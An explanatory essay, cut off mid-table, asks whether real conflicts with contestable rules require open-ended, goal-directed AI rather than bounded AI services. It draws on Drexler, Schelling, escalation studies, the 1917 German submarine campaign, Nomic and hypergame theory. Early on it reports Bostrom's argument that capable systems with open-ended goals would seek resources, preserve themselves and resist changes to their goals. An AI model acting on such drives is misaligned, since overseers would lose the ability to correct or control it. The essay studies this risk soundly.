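# Fixed Rules and Contestable Rules: Whether Open-World Conflict Requires Goal-Directed AI

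## What is the dispute about games, conflict and goal-directed AI?

Researchers have built AI systems that beat leading human players at Go, poker and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Each system plays to win the current game and has no goal beyond that. The dispute is about whether AI of this kind could also cope with a real conflict, such as a war, a trade quarrel or a border standoff. One side argues that it could not, because a real opponent can change the rules, raise the stakes or do something nobody had thought of, and only a system that pursues an open-ended goal over months or years could keep up. The other side argues that people can meet such an opponent by using AI systems for limited tasks and keeping the long-term goals for themselves.

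The answer matters for AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wide range of final goals would give a capable system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. That reasoning applies much less to a task with an end than to goals of indefinite scope and duration. If winning conflicts requires a system with an open-ended goal, rival states have a strong motive to build the kind of AI that safety researchers fear most. Otherwise, they can still fight each other with AI without that particular danger.

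### Services and agents

The second side takes its vocabulary from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another piece of software. An AI service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

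Drexler's standard example of an AI service is machine translation. A translation system might draw on vast knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, and more knowledge would improve it, but it uses all of that knowledge to translate the sentence it is given. Breadth of knowledge therefore cannot be what separates a service from something more worrying. A narrow subject doesn't guarantee that a system is a service either. Drexler recalls a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made around 1990: a system whose only aim was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. A chess program with one computer and ninety minutes on its clock counts as a service because, unlike Minsky's system, it has a limit on its effort.

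A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its own steps in pursuit of an outcome in the world. Such an agent can also provide a service, and this overlap causes a good deal of confusion. For example, an AI system asked to repair a software fault may work for hours, choosing which files to read and what to try next, then hand over the repair and stop. Drexler does not object to systems like this, and counts stable, task-focused agents as services. The agents in dispute have two further properties. Their goal is open-ended, with no point of completion and no preset limit on scope, and they persist, carrying the goal from one task to the next. "Make the firm as rich as possible" is an open-ended goal, while "prepare this year's accounts" is a bounded one.

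Drexler's general thesis is that a world with enough services would have little use for a general-purpose agent of the disputed sort. People want AI to do particular jobs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent, and no single job needs every competence. A client whose needs keep changing does need a way to get new competences, but developing a new AI system is itself a set of jobs that can each be automated: finding out what the client wants, then designing, testing, monitoring and upgrading the system. If all these jobs are automated, the services include one that develops new services. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. In a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and that a new word was needed because people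 who say "general" usually have an agent in mind.

What would a general agent add to this? Drexler titled one chapter of the 2019 report "AGI agents offer no compelling value". To pack the whole business of research and development into a single self-modifying system would make that system harder to build and harder to check. Separate services allow engineers to test each part by itself and to set rival systems to work criticising one another's proposals. The thesis covers armed rivalry as well. Military competition, like commercial competition, does not in Drexler's view call for open-ended, self-directed agents, and military strategy appears in the report on a list of services that developers could build as distinct systems. (Drexler also doubts that competition would force leaders to hand their strategic decisions to AI.)

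Drexler expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and concedes that no bright line separates safe services from dangerous agents. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic reading, interprets Drexler as saying that agents are possible but that AI could have large effects without them, and adds that Drexler does not address many important questions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019) that services would come first but doubted that they would stay ahead. In many fields, systems trained as a whole have overtaken systems assembled from designed parts, and Shah expected a unified agent, once anyone could build one, to outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

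Neither of them described the language models of the following years exactly. One general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, which fits Shah's point about unified systems better than a picture of many specialised ones. Yet people mostly use such a model one job at a time, as they would a service. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI through many improving services rather than one inscrutable agent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a restatement from around the start of 2026, Drexler keeps his original position. He observes that software sold as "agentic" mostly organises work on particular tasks. He also extends the claim to undertakings of any size, which can be run without a single mind controlling the whole, as the Moon landings were. Some systems would draft competing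 plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out pieces with fixed budgets, and monitors would report back so that people could revise.

Moon landings, however, have no opponent. Somebody could accept everything Drexler says about translation and spacecraft and still think that conflict is the exception.

### What the rules of a game fix

The case for an exception starts from the fact that a game's rules settle six things before play begins: who plays, which moves exist, what counts as winning, what each side can know, who enforces the rules, and when the game ends. A contest has *fixed rules* if all six are settled before play and no player can change them by playing. It has *contestable rules* if a participant can change at least one of them during the conflict.

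Go is at one end of this scale, and the trade dispute between the United States and China, which became serious with the American tariffs of 2018, is close to the other.

| | Go | The US–China trade dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Two players, Black and White | Two governments at first; in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, at American urging, restricted their own exports of chip-making machines |
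| Which moves exist | Place a stone on one of 361 points, subject to a few prohibitions, or pass, or resign | Tariffs at first; then American limits on exports of advanced chips (2022) and Chinese licences for exports of rare earths (2025) |
| What counts as winning | The higher score under a method of counting that both players accept beforehand | Washington has at various times sought a smaller trade deficit, an end to forced transfers of technology, and a lasting lead in chips |
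| What each side can know | The whole board and every past move | Whatever the other government publishes, leaks or fails to hide, mixed with bluff |
| Who enforces | A referee whom neither player can dismiss | A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the American tariffs in 2020; Washington appealed to a body that could not sit, because Washington had blocked the appointment of its members |
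| When it ends | Two passes in a row, a resignation, or an expired clock | A "phase one" agreement in January 2020 left most tariffs in place, and the dispute went on |

Even what counts as part of the second contest is in doubt, which is never true of a game of Go. American officials have described the chip controls as a matter of national security that has nothing to do with trade. If they are right, the table has mixed two disputes together.

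The six features also affect one another, so a player who changes one often changes several. When a third government joins, for example, it brings moves that neither of the first two had, and its own idea of a good outcome and of when to stop.

Fixed rules can be complex, and they can hide information from players. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has compared games and war at some length. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, puts the number of actions open to a StarCraft II player at any moment at about 10<sup>26</sup>, and players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. But the game's designers have settled what those actions are, what the map hides and from whom. Poker is the clearest example. A player does not know which cards the opponent holds, but knows that they came from a deck of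 52 and that the opponent cannot add another. The complete list of moves open to a player is the *action space*, and in a game with fixed rules it is set before play begins, however long it is.

"Contestable" means only that some participant can change at least one of the six features, not that the conflict is lawless. Most of a trade dispute follows procedures that nobody tries to change. Customs officers still classify goods, ships still dock, and governments still publish tariff schedules.

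Rittel and Webber (1973) drew a similar distinction in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, which dealt with social policy problems such as street crime and the routing of roads. They called the problems of chess players and mathematicians "tame" and those of planners "wicked", in the sense of vicious or tricky. Someone looking for checkmate in five moves knows exactly what the task is and can tell when it is done, and the finite rules of chess cover every position that can arise. Planners facing a wicked problem have no such way to tell when the work is complete, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also have no fixed list of permitted measures, since anyone may propose one that nobody had considered. Because people in a plural society disagree about what is good, Rittel and Webber thought it made no sense to speak of an "optimal" solution to a social problem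 without first imposing severe qualifications.

Three of the six features appear here in different words: the moves, the meaning of winning, and the ending. The match is incomplete because an adversary, unlike street crime, studies the planner's last measure and designs its next move to defeat it. Conflict is therefore, if anything, a more wicked problem than street crime.

A problem's lack of a stopping rule doesn't determine how long any one agent must work on it. The planners in this account are officials with budgets and terms of office. They take up a problem that will outlast them, do some work on it, and stop.

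### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument for the exception can go into five steps.

1. AI systems win games without holding any goal that outlasts the game.
2. Games have fixed rules.
3. Real conflicts have contestable rules.
4. Success under contestable rules demands the persistent pursuit of an open-ended goal.
5. So goal-directed agents with open-ended goals have a place in conflict that AI services cannot fill.

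The first step is true, provided that it leaves room for planning inside the game. Game-playing systems pursue a win, and some plan far ahead to get it. AlphaZero, a chess system from DeepMind, gives up pieces early for an advantage that arrives many moves later. But these systems pursue nothing beyond the final position. AlphaGo, the same company's Go system, maximises its chance of winning the current game without regard to later ones, and as Scharre notes, it will protect a narrow lead instead of trying to widen it. This makes it a service in the sense of the previous pages, and both Drexler and Shah classify it as one. Drexler lists beating Go masters beside translation and face recognition, and Shah counts as a service any system that learns to act within separate episodes, each with its own end. An advocate of step four therefore has to show more than that conflict takes foresight,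 because a bounded system can have it.

Step two is true almost by definition. The one complication is that publishers revise computer games, which troubled the engineers behind at least one famous system. But these revisions come from outside the contest, and no player can bring one about by playing well.

Scharre, who supplies much of the material for the first three steps, states the third more strongly than the argument requires, describing combat as a place "where there are no rules". Soldiers and lawyers would dispute that, but the argument needs only one contestable feature, and the trade dispute above has six.

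The argument therefore depends on step four, and the evidence for the other three steps does not bear on it. Winning at Go does not show what it takes to win outside the game. Scharre, for one, does not take step four. Scharre worries that game-playing systems are brittle, meaning that they tend to do badly after even modest changes to the game. Scharre recommends that the American armed forces do more prototyping, experimentation and wargaming with AI, and does not call for AI with lasting goals.

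Step four is appealing partly because it is easy to confuse adapting to a new rule with holding a lasting goal, though someone can do either without the other. Adapting means noticing that the situation has changed, working out what is now possible, and acting competently in it. Tax advisers do this every few years when they learn a new tax code, find what it permits, and apply it for their clients. But the lasting wish to pay less tax is the client's, and an adviser can drop it at the end of the afternoon. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, held a lasting goal without adapting. He went on fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he did not believe that the Second World War was over, so he failed to take in a change in the last of the six features, the ending.

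So persistence doesn't guarantee adaptation, and an adviser can adapt without it. Step four still has some force, though, because instructions are written for a particular situation. Suppose a government asks an AI service to find the tariff schedule that will do most to reduce a trade deficit, and the other side responds by cutting off a mineral that the country's factories need. The service can go on producing excellent tariff schedules, but they no longer address the main problem. Someone or something must now decide what a good outcome would be under the new conditions, and that requires an aim that still applies after the change. The more often an adversary changes the rules, the more often the old instructions become inadequate.

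This shows that there must be a lasting aim somewhere, but not where. In the tariff case the obvious holder is the government, the *principal* on whose behalf the service works, and it can write a new instruction. An advocate of step four has to explain why that arrangement would fail, or at least why it would lose to an opponent whose AI system held the aim itself and needed no new instructions. The second version is easier to defend. It drops the word "demands" and claims only an advantage, though a large enough advantage would still make states want such agents. It also turns the step into a claim about the speed and quality of decisions, which evidence could support or weaken.

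A lasting goal also differs from an open-ended one. Even if an AI had to hold a goal of its own through repeated changes of rules, that goal might still have a limit. A navy ordered to keep a strait open until a treaty takes effect has a goal that lasts for months, through any number of surprises from the other side, but ends on a particular date.

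## How do adversaries change the rules and the stakes of a conflict?

Much of what scholars know about how the rules of a conflict change comes from American strategists of the Cold War. They wanted to know whether a war between nuclear powers could stop short of destroying both, so they had to ask why any war has limits at all. Wars have limits even though no authority enforces them, and even though enemies can seldom negotiate in the middle of a war and would have little reason to trust each other if they did. In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, for example, the United States had atomic bombs and did not use them.

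### Limits that nobody signs

Most later writers have built on the economist Thomas Schelling's explanation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that enemies settle on limits by tacit bargaining, in which each side guesses what the other will accept and acts on that guess. This works only if the two guesses match. Schelling tested whether people could do this by giving puzzles to an informal sample of respondents.

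In one puzzle, two players commanded opposing forces on the same map. Each wanted as much ground as possible, and neither wanted a battle. Without communicating, each had to draw a line for their troops to occupy, and the forces would clash if the lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap. The map showed several roads and one river. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the river, and the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

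Adversaries can settle on a river as a boundary because it is conspicuous and there is only one. The boundary need not be fair, and one side may lose valuable ground by accepting it. An army that retreats to a river can expect the enemy to believe that it will make a stand there. If it stopped somewhere in an open plain instead, the enemy would see no sign that it had finished retreating.

Schelling thought that limits in real wars arise in much the same way. In Korea the 38th parallel was an arbitrary line, but everybody knew where it was. "No atomic weapons" was a clearer limit than "only small atomic weapons" could be. In the Second World War the major powers had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which enemies who were not talking could not have settled. Schelling returned to the case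 in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he doubted that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, could explain the restraint by itself. The treaty gave both sides an agreement they could choose to keep, but only the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it.

Like a rule of Go, a limit of this sort excludes certain moves, but either side can break it. Often neither does, because a side that breaks one limit cannot be sure that both will settle on another in time, and it may prefer a limited defeat to that risk. Since there are few conspicuous stopping places, a side that does break a limit usually escalates by a large step.

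A side can also exploit the danger that the limits will fail. If a nuclear power threatens all-out war over a small provocation, its opponent will doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicide. Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. If two people share a rowing boat and one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other need not believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat, the other has reason to row, because the boat may tip over even if neither of them wants it to. A limited war between great powers creates a similar risk. Commanders misread orders, radars give false alarms, and each side may misjudge how the other will react, so neither side fully controls whether the war becomes general.

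Even a small risk of disaster can coerce an opponent. Schelling imagined a pressure that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent chance of enormous disaster for every week that the opponent refuses to comply. After ten weeks the total chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent, and after a year it is about 41 per cent. The side willing to bear this risk for longer gets its way. A quarrel over a small island can therefore put national survival at stake, although neither government has changed its demands. Introducing a new weapon or sending troops into a new area also adds to the pressure, even where it has little military value, because everyone becomes less confident that the war will stay under control.

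### Crossing a line

If limits are conspicuous lines, then escalation is more than an increase in violence. This is the central idea of *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), the political scientist Richard Smoke's study of five wars from the Seven Years' War to the Spanish Civil War. Smoke holds that an act escalates a war when it crosses a limit both sides recognise and the side crossing it cannot know everything that will follow. By this definition, firing one shell at a neutral country is an escalation, while firing a thousand more on the same front is not.

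*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the US Air Force, defines escalation slightly differently. An increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict counts as escalation if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The other side may not know the threshold exists. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site purely for practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the introduction of a new weapon as a major escalation.

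Better spying would sometimes have prevented such a mistake, but not always. As RAND points out, a government often has no view of how it would react to an act until somebody commits it. American analysts could not say with confidence what their own government would do if an enemy deliberately destroyed its satellites. An adversary's reaction, unlike a hidden card in poker, may not be settled yet when a player needs to know it.

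The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, published in *On Escalation* (1965). Its 44 rungs run from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", and more than half involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn wrote that a state could escalate by fighting more intensely, widening the area of the fighting, or doing both, which he called compounding. RAND uses "vertical escalation" for greater intensity, such as new weapons or new kinds of target, and "horizontal escalation" for a wider area. It adds political escalation, in which a state adopts more extreme aims or drops restraints such as those that protect civilians. *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by two Chinese colonels, also counts finance and the news media among the means of war.

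RAND objects to Kahn's escalation ladder on two grounds. First, nobody can say for certain whether bombing a city with conventional explosives is a higher or lower rung than gassing a military camp. Second, people do not climb ladders by accident, but states often escalate without meaning to. RAND therefore prefers the image of climbers on a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. A third weakness, that the ladder is not a complete action space, matters more for the comparison with games. Although Kahn was a specialist trying to be thorough, none of his 44 rungs covers a war fought with chemical or biological weapons but without nuclear ones.

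States sometimes escalate a conflict deliberately, because they expect to gain, and sometimes inadvertently, because they don't see what an intended act will mean to the other side. In the autumn of 1950 the United Nations force in Korea drove north, and China entered the war. Historians long supposed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, provoked China, but Chinese records later suggested that the line that mattered to Beijing was the 38th parallel. The parallel was the kind of conspicuous line Schelling favored, but it failed because China's warnings were too subtle for Washington to grasp what crossing it would mean. Escalation can also be accidental. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin bombing British cities in earnest.

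Threats can deter only deliberate escalation. A state can reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation by telling the enemy which actions it would treat as escalation, and of accidental escalation through discipline and training in its own forces. In Korea and over London, the rules changed without anyone intending to change them.

### Who gains from a wider fight

The participant that deliberately changes the rules of a conflict is often the one that is losing. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained why in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), a book about American domestic politics. Every fight has an audience, which is usually far stronger than the fighters. The winning side wants to keep the audience out, but the losing side has reason to draw it in because more participants may change the outcome. Schattschneider concluded that a conflict's most important feature is its scope,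 meaning who takes part.

William Riker, another political scientist, found a second method, and in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) gave it the name "heresthetic", from a Greek word for choosing. A loser can add a new issue. When people disagree along one line, say more or less public spending, a position in the middle can hold a stable majority. Once a second issue cuts across the first, some members of that majority will usually prefer an alternative to the position that had united them, and the majority can break up. Riker's favourite case is Abraham Lincoln's question to Stephen Douglas at Freeport, Illinois, in 1858: could the settlers of a territory lawfully keep slavery out before it became a state? To say yes would please Illinois and anger the South, and to say no would do the reverse. Douglas said yes and kept a seat in the Senate. Two years later the Democrats split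 over slavery in the territories, and Lincoln won the presidency with about 40 per cent of the vote. (Douglas had given the same answer before, so the question itself may have mattered less than Riker supposed.)

Iraq tried to bring both a new participant and a new issue into the Gulf War of 1991. While losing to a coalition that included several Arab states, it fired missiles at Israel, which was not in the war. If Israel had struck back, it would have brought in the Arab–Israeli conflict, on which the coalition's members disagreed. Israel stayed out, and the attempt failed.

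The motive to widen a war tends to grow as the war goes on. RAND observes that thresholds that once seemed forbidding look easier to cross as losses mount. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) similarly argues in *Back to the Brink* that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself. But a state that widens a war cannot choose which side outsiders will join.

### Germany's submarines, 1917

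By the end of 1916 the armies on the Western Front were deadlocked, and a British naval blockade was causing severe hunger in Germany. German submarines were sinking merchant ships bound for Britain, but under restrictions. The main one was that a submarine should normally warn a ship and let the crew get off before sinking it. Germany had dropped these restrictions before and then restored them, largely to avoid war with the United States. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the Admiralty Staff, proposed dropping them again, this time permanently.

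The memorandum of Holtzendorff (1916) is an unusually explicit piece of strategic reasoning. It put the shipping that supplied Britain at about 10.75 million tons: 6.75 million British, 0.9 million belonging to Britain's allies and 3 million neutral. (These add up to 10.65 million.) Submarines that could attack without warning would sink 600,000 tons a month. They would also frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships, or 1.2 million tons. After five months Britain's ocean trade would therefore have shrunk by

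(5 × 600,000 + 1,200,000) ÷ 10,750,000 ≈ 39 per cent.

Holtzendorff thought no country could withstand the losses from an unrestricted submarine campaign, and that England would "be forced to sue for peace within five months". By his estimate, a campaign under the existing restrictions would sink 400,000 tons of shipping a month and cut England's trade by only about 18 per cent. The unrestricted campaign had to start by 1 February, so that peace would come before the harvest of August 1917. Otherwise he expected Germany to lose under the existing rules, because the war would exhaust every side and that would be fatal for Germany.

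The admiral considered how the other players would respond and dismissed each possibility. He thought Britain could not ration food because its government lacked the authority and its people the discipline. War with the United States was serious and should be avoided if possible, but he expected it to have little effect, because American soldiers could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, and money could not replace ships. Germany's leaders knew that the plan might bring America into the war, but the navy's estimates made that prospect moot for many of them, according to the John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader 2026* (2026). They approved the plan on 9 January 1917.

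The submarines sank as much shipping as the admiral had promised. The historian Holger Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, gives average sinkings of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. The staff's detailed forecast had been 600,000 and then 500,000, so the six-month total was about 3.53 million tons against a predicted 3.4 million. Losses had been much lower before the change. The website WWI Today puts Allied losses between October 1916 and January 1917 at 308,000 to 341,000 tons a month, below even Holtzendorff's own estimate for recent months. But Britain did not sue for peace in August 1917 or afterwards.

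Part of the explanation is how Britain managed its food supply. The government introduced mild rationing after all. It had millers mix other flours with wheat for "war bread", which saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat flour in 1917 and 1918. County officials could now make farmers plough up grassland, and farmers ploughed about a million acres of it in 1917. A food controller came to oversee 90 per cent of the country's imports. The forecast was also based on the wrong measure. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, and the government could put grain ahead of other cargoes. Herwig adds that the German experts left out most of the world's shipping, which Britain could requisition or obtain by other means.

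The Allies also used convoys, in which warships escorted groups of merchant ships. Holtzendorff's staff had considered convoys too, and concluded that they would be slow, clog the ports and give submarines an excellent target. But by Herwig's count, the Allies lost only 393 of the 95,000 ships they convoyed across the Atlantic. Convoys explain why the danger did not return, but not how Britain lasted until August, because they became common only that summer and submarines were sinking ships on schedule until then.

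The United States declared war on 6 April 1917. The admiral was right on one point, since only 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of the year. But American credit kept Britain solvent, and by the summer of 1918 soldiers were arriving at a rate of 10,000 a day. Nearly half of the 962,000 whom the US Navy escorted to France sailed in eighteen large German liners that the war had trapped in American harbours. The memorandum had assured its readers that crews would disable most of these ships.

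Germany's submarines sank as much tonnage as forecast, so the size of the fleet cannot be why the forecast of peace failed, although Herwig puts much of the blame on a shortage of submarines. Germany had 111 when the campaign began, and on average only 32 were on patrol in the waters that mattered, whereas a 1914 study had called for at least 222. A bigger fleet might have won, but even with the fleet Germany had, failure was not inevitable. In April 1917 Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American visitor that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses, and that he saw no way to stop them.

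The German experts wrongly assumed that sinking enough tonnage would make Britain surrender. They treated the British economy as a machine that would stop once enough parts were missing. They had just changed one rule themselves, by adding a move that both sides had treated as out of bounds, yet they calculated as though the other rules would stay the same. Even the plan's critics, including the sociologist Max Weber, mostly argued against it in the admiral's own statistical terms.

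The case has some relevance to the claim that contestable rules call for the persistent pursuit of an open-ended goal. Germany had such a goal. The memorandum ties the campaign to the country's future as a world power, and at about the same time Holtzendorff sent the Kaiser a long list of worldwide war aims. Having this goal did not help the staff foresee Britain's use of war bread. The British adaptation came largely from officials with limited jobs. Different officials controlled food, allocated ships and organised escorts, while the cabinet held the aim that connected these jobs, which was to stay in the war. One war between human organisations proves little about machines, but it counts against the idea that the side with the larger ambition will adapt better.

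### Why most conflicts stay limited

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran widened and then narrowed again within twelve days. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders on 13 June, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. On 22 June the United States joined the war and dropped fourteen of its heaviest conventional bombs on two uranium enrichment plants. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. In ten days the war had gained a new belligerent, a new weapon and a new country under fire. But Iran had given notice of the strike on Al Udeid, nobody died in it, and Iranian officials announced that they had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. A matching number is conspicuous in the same way as Schelling's river. A ceasefire followed on 24 June, but it did not settle the dispute, and in February 2026 the United States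 and Israel began a new war on Iran.

Such restraint supports an objection to the third step of the argument for goal-directed agents. If most conflicts stay within limits, their rules may be nearly as fixed as those of a game. According to RAND, almost all wars are limited to some degree. Wars seldom reach the utmost exertion toward which Clausewitz said they tend in theory. Even in the Second World War, the belligerents respected most neutral territory and mostly refrained from using some weapons.

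RAND gives two main reasons why states hold back from escalating. First, escalation has drawbacks, such as heavier casualties, hostile opinion abroad or a bad conscience, and it may not improve the odds of victory enough to justify them. Second, an escalation that looks advantageous by itself may set off a chain of replies that leaves everyone worse off. American leaders held back in Vietnam partly because they feared that China or the Soviet Union would intervene, as China had in Korea. RAND also describes pressures toward escalation. For example, states can escalate by accident but hardly ever de-escalate by accident, and a side that has broken a limit can rarely restore it while the war lasts.

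Unlimited war is rare, but the rules of a war can change even while it stays limited. China, a formidable power, entered the Korean War after it began, yet the war ended without the use of atomic weapons. Even a limit that holds is contestable, because it lasts only as long as both sides prefer it to the alternative, and that preference can shift when one side starts to lose.

The objection has force if adversaries change the rules seldom and slowly, because a government can then notice the change and write its AI systems new instructions. German leaders argued over unrestricted submarine warfare for almost two years before they settled on it, and Britain then had months to find ways to counter it. Schelling, by contrast, worried that each side in a restrained nuclear war might have only a brief, busy moment to decide whether the war was still limited or a total war had begun, and that twelve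 hours' confusion over how to get in touch could reduce the chances of keeping the war limited.

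## Can rule changes be written into a larger game?

Unrestricted submarine warfare looks like a change of rules only if Germany's possible moves are listed without it. If the list includes it, and the game also allows for convoys, war bread and an American declaration of war, the events of 1917 are ordinary play in a larger game. A game theorist can treat tariffs, export licences and missiles fired at a neutral country in the same way, since each was available to a participant all along. On this view, contestable rules are fixed rules that have been described badly. Step three of the argument for goal-directed agents, that real conflicts have contestable rules, would then mean only that the modelled game was too small, and a system that plays games well would need only a larger game.

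### A game about its own rules

Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, seems to support this objection. *A Game of Self-Amendment* describes it as a game in which changing the rules is a move. It begins with 29 rules, which Suber published with a commentary as *Nomic*. On each turn a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then throws a die and adds the number to a score. The first to reach 100 points wins. Suber deliberately made the scoring dull so that players would soon replace it. At first a change needs a unanimous vote, but after two rounds a simple majority is enough. Sixteen of the rules are labeled "immutable", but players can amend one like any other rule once they have voted unanimously to make it mutable.

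Players of Nomic can therefore change all six things that the rules of Go settle in advance. They can admit new players, ban a kind of move, hold secret ballots, replace the judge who settles disputes, end the game early or decide that the lowest score wins. Nomic's rules are fully contestable, yet people play it around a table without much trouble. A programmer could describe it as a game with fixed rules in which the current rulebook is part of the position, much as the right to castle is part of the position in chess.

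The larger-game description needs one instruction that never changes, which is to follow whatever rulebook is now in force. In Nomic this instruction is Rule 101, and the players may repeal it. After *Scientific American* published the game, a German philosopher wrote to Suber insisting that Rule 101 belonged outside the list, in a shell that players could not change. The larger-game objection requires the same thing. Suber thought the proposal missed the point of the game, and that players who repealed the rule would deserve what they got.

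It is hard to see how another set of human rules could supply such a shell for a real conflict. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) argues against the theory that every valid change of law must draw its authority from an earlier and higher law. If that were so, a lawful regime would need an infinite series of lawful predecessors, and no legal system could ever have started. At some point, a revolution or an agreement has to create authority that it did not inherit. The same problem arises in Nomic, where every change is supposed to come from the existing rules, but Suber reports that some games have had revolutions and oppressive coups.

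A defender of the objection can answer that the outermost game consists of whatever is physically possible. Neither Germany nor Britain could amend the range of a submarine. This stops the regress, but nobody has written down everything that is physically possible, whereas both players know the rules of Go because people wrote them down. Even in Nomic, where each proposal is a written text, someone could in principle list every proposal short enough to fit on an index card and still not know what each would do once adopted. Suber thought it impossible to anticipate all the paradoxes that players might create, so he included a rule that if nobody can settle whether a move is legal, the first player unable to complete a turn wins.

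### What a standard game assumes

It therefore matters whether the players have the complete list, and standard game theory assumes that they do. It treats the structure of the game as common knowledge, meaning that every player knows who is playing, which moves exist and what each outcome is worth, knows that the others know this, and so on without end.

Players in such a game can still be ignorant of many things. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse a player who does not know, say, whether the opponent is strong or weak. The analyst assumes that chance set the opponent's strength before play began, with probabilities that everyone knows. Much of the larger-game objection's appeal comes from this method, which can treat many kinds of doubt as an extra move by chance. But Halpern and Rêgo (2007) point out in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that it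 works only if the players are aware of every possible move. One of their counterexamples is a war in which one side has a technology that the other has not thought of.

*Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than thinking it unlikely. A commander who puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent can prepare for it a little, but one who has never thought of the attack has no estimate of its chance. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player becomes aware of a new one. Standard game theory can model learning but not discovery. Schipper quotes the economist G. L. S. Shackle's 1972 complaint that the theory of games eliminates "surprise, the most powerful and incisive element in the whole art of war".

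Decisions by one person without an opponent have the same limit. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage, gave the standard justification for maximising expected utility, but Savage did not think that anyone could apply the principle to life as a whole. Even someone planning a picnic could not weigh every possible policy against every possible state of the world. People instead decide within what Savage called *small worlds*, simplified descriptions that ignore most distinctions, and hope that a fuller description would not reverse the choice. Savage had no rule for picking a good small world and left the matter to judgement and experience.

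### When each side plays a different game

If the players may have different lists, each list can be modelled separately. Peter Bennett did this in 1977 and called the result a *hypergame*. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) represents a hypergame for *n* players as a set of games G<sub>1</sub>, G<sub>2</sub>, … G<sub>n</sub>, where G<sub>1</sub> is the game as player 1 perceives it, with its own list of players, moves and preferences. One of its examples is rock-paper-scissors with a player who does not know that scissors exists. With the usual scoring, that player should choose paper, which beats rock and draws with paper, while rock at best draws. This reasoning is correct for the game the player perceives, but the player loses if the opponent chooses scissors.

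Hypergames have levels. At the first level, no player realises that they perceive different games. At the second, at least one player realises this and so also has a model of the other's game. A hypergame with *p* players and *n* levels contains *p*<sup>n</sup> games, so two players at the third level already need eight. Brumley (2003) gives this count in *HYPANT*, which describes a program built to do the tedious analysis.

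The best-known application is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed in 1979. In Brumley's summary, the French believed that Germany could attack either the Maginot line in the south or Belgium in the north, and had a sound answer to each. Bennett and Dando found nothing wrong with the French plan by the standards of game theory, since it covered every move in the game the French perceived. But Germany had a third move, an attack through the wooded hills of the Ardennes.

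The French case is a weaker example of unawareness than it looks. The French knew about the Ardennes but disregarded an attack there because they believed it infeasible, much as Holtzendorff's staff considered convoys and rejected them. A hypergame leaves a move off a player's list whether the player dismissed it or never thought of it. The difference matters in practice because a colleague can argue for restoring a dismissed move to the list with some small probability.

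A complete list does not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2021) constructs a game in which Alice and Bob both know every move. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice plays a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

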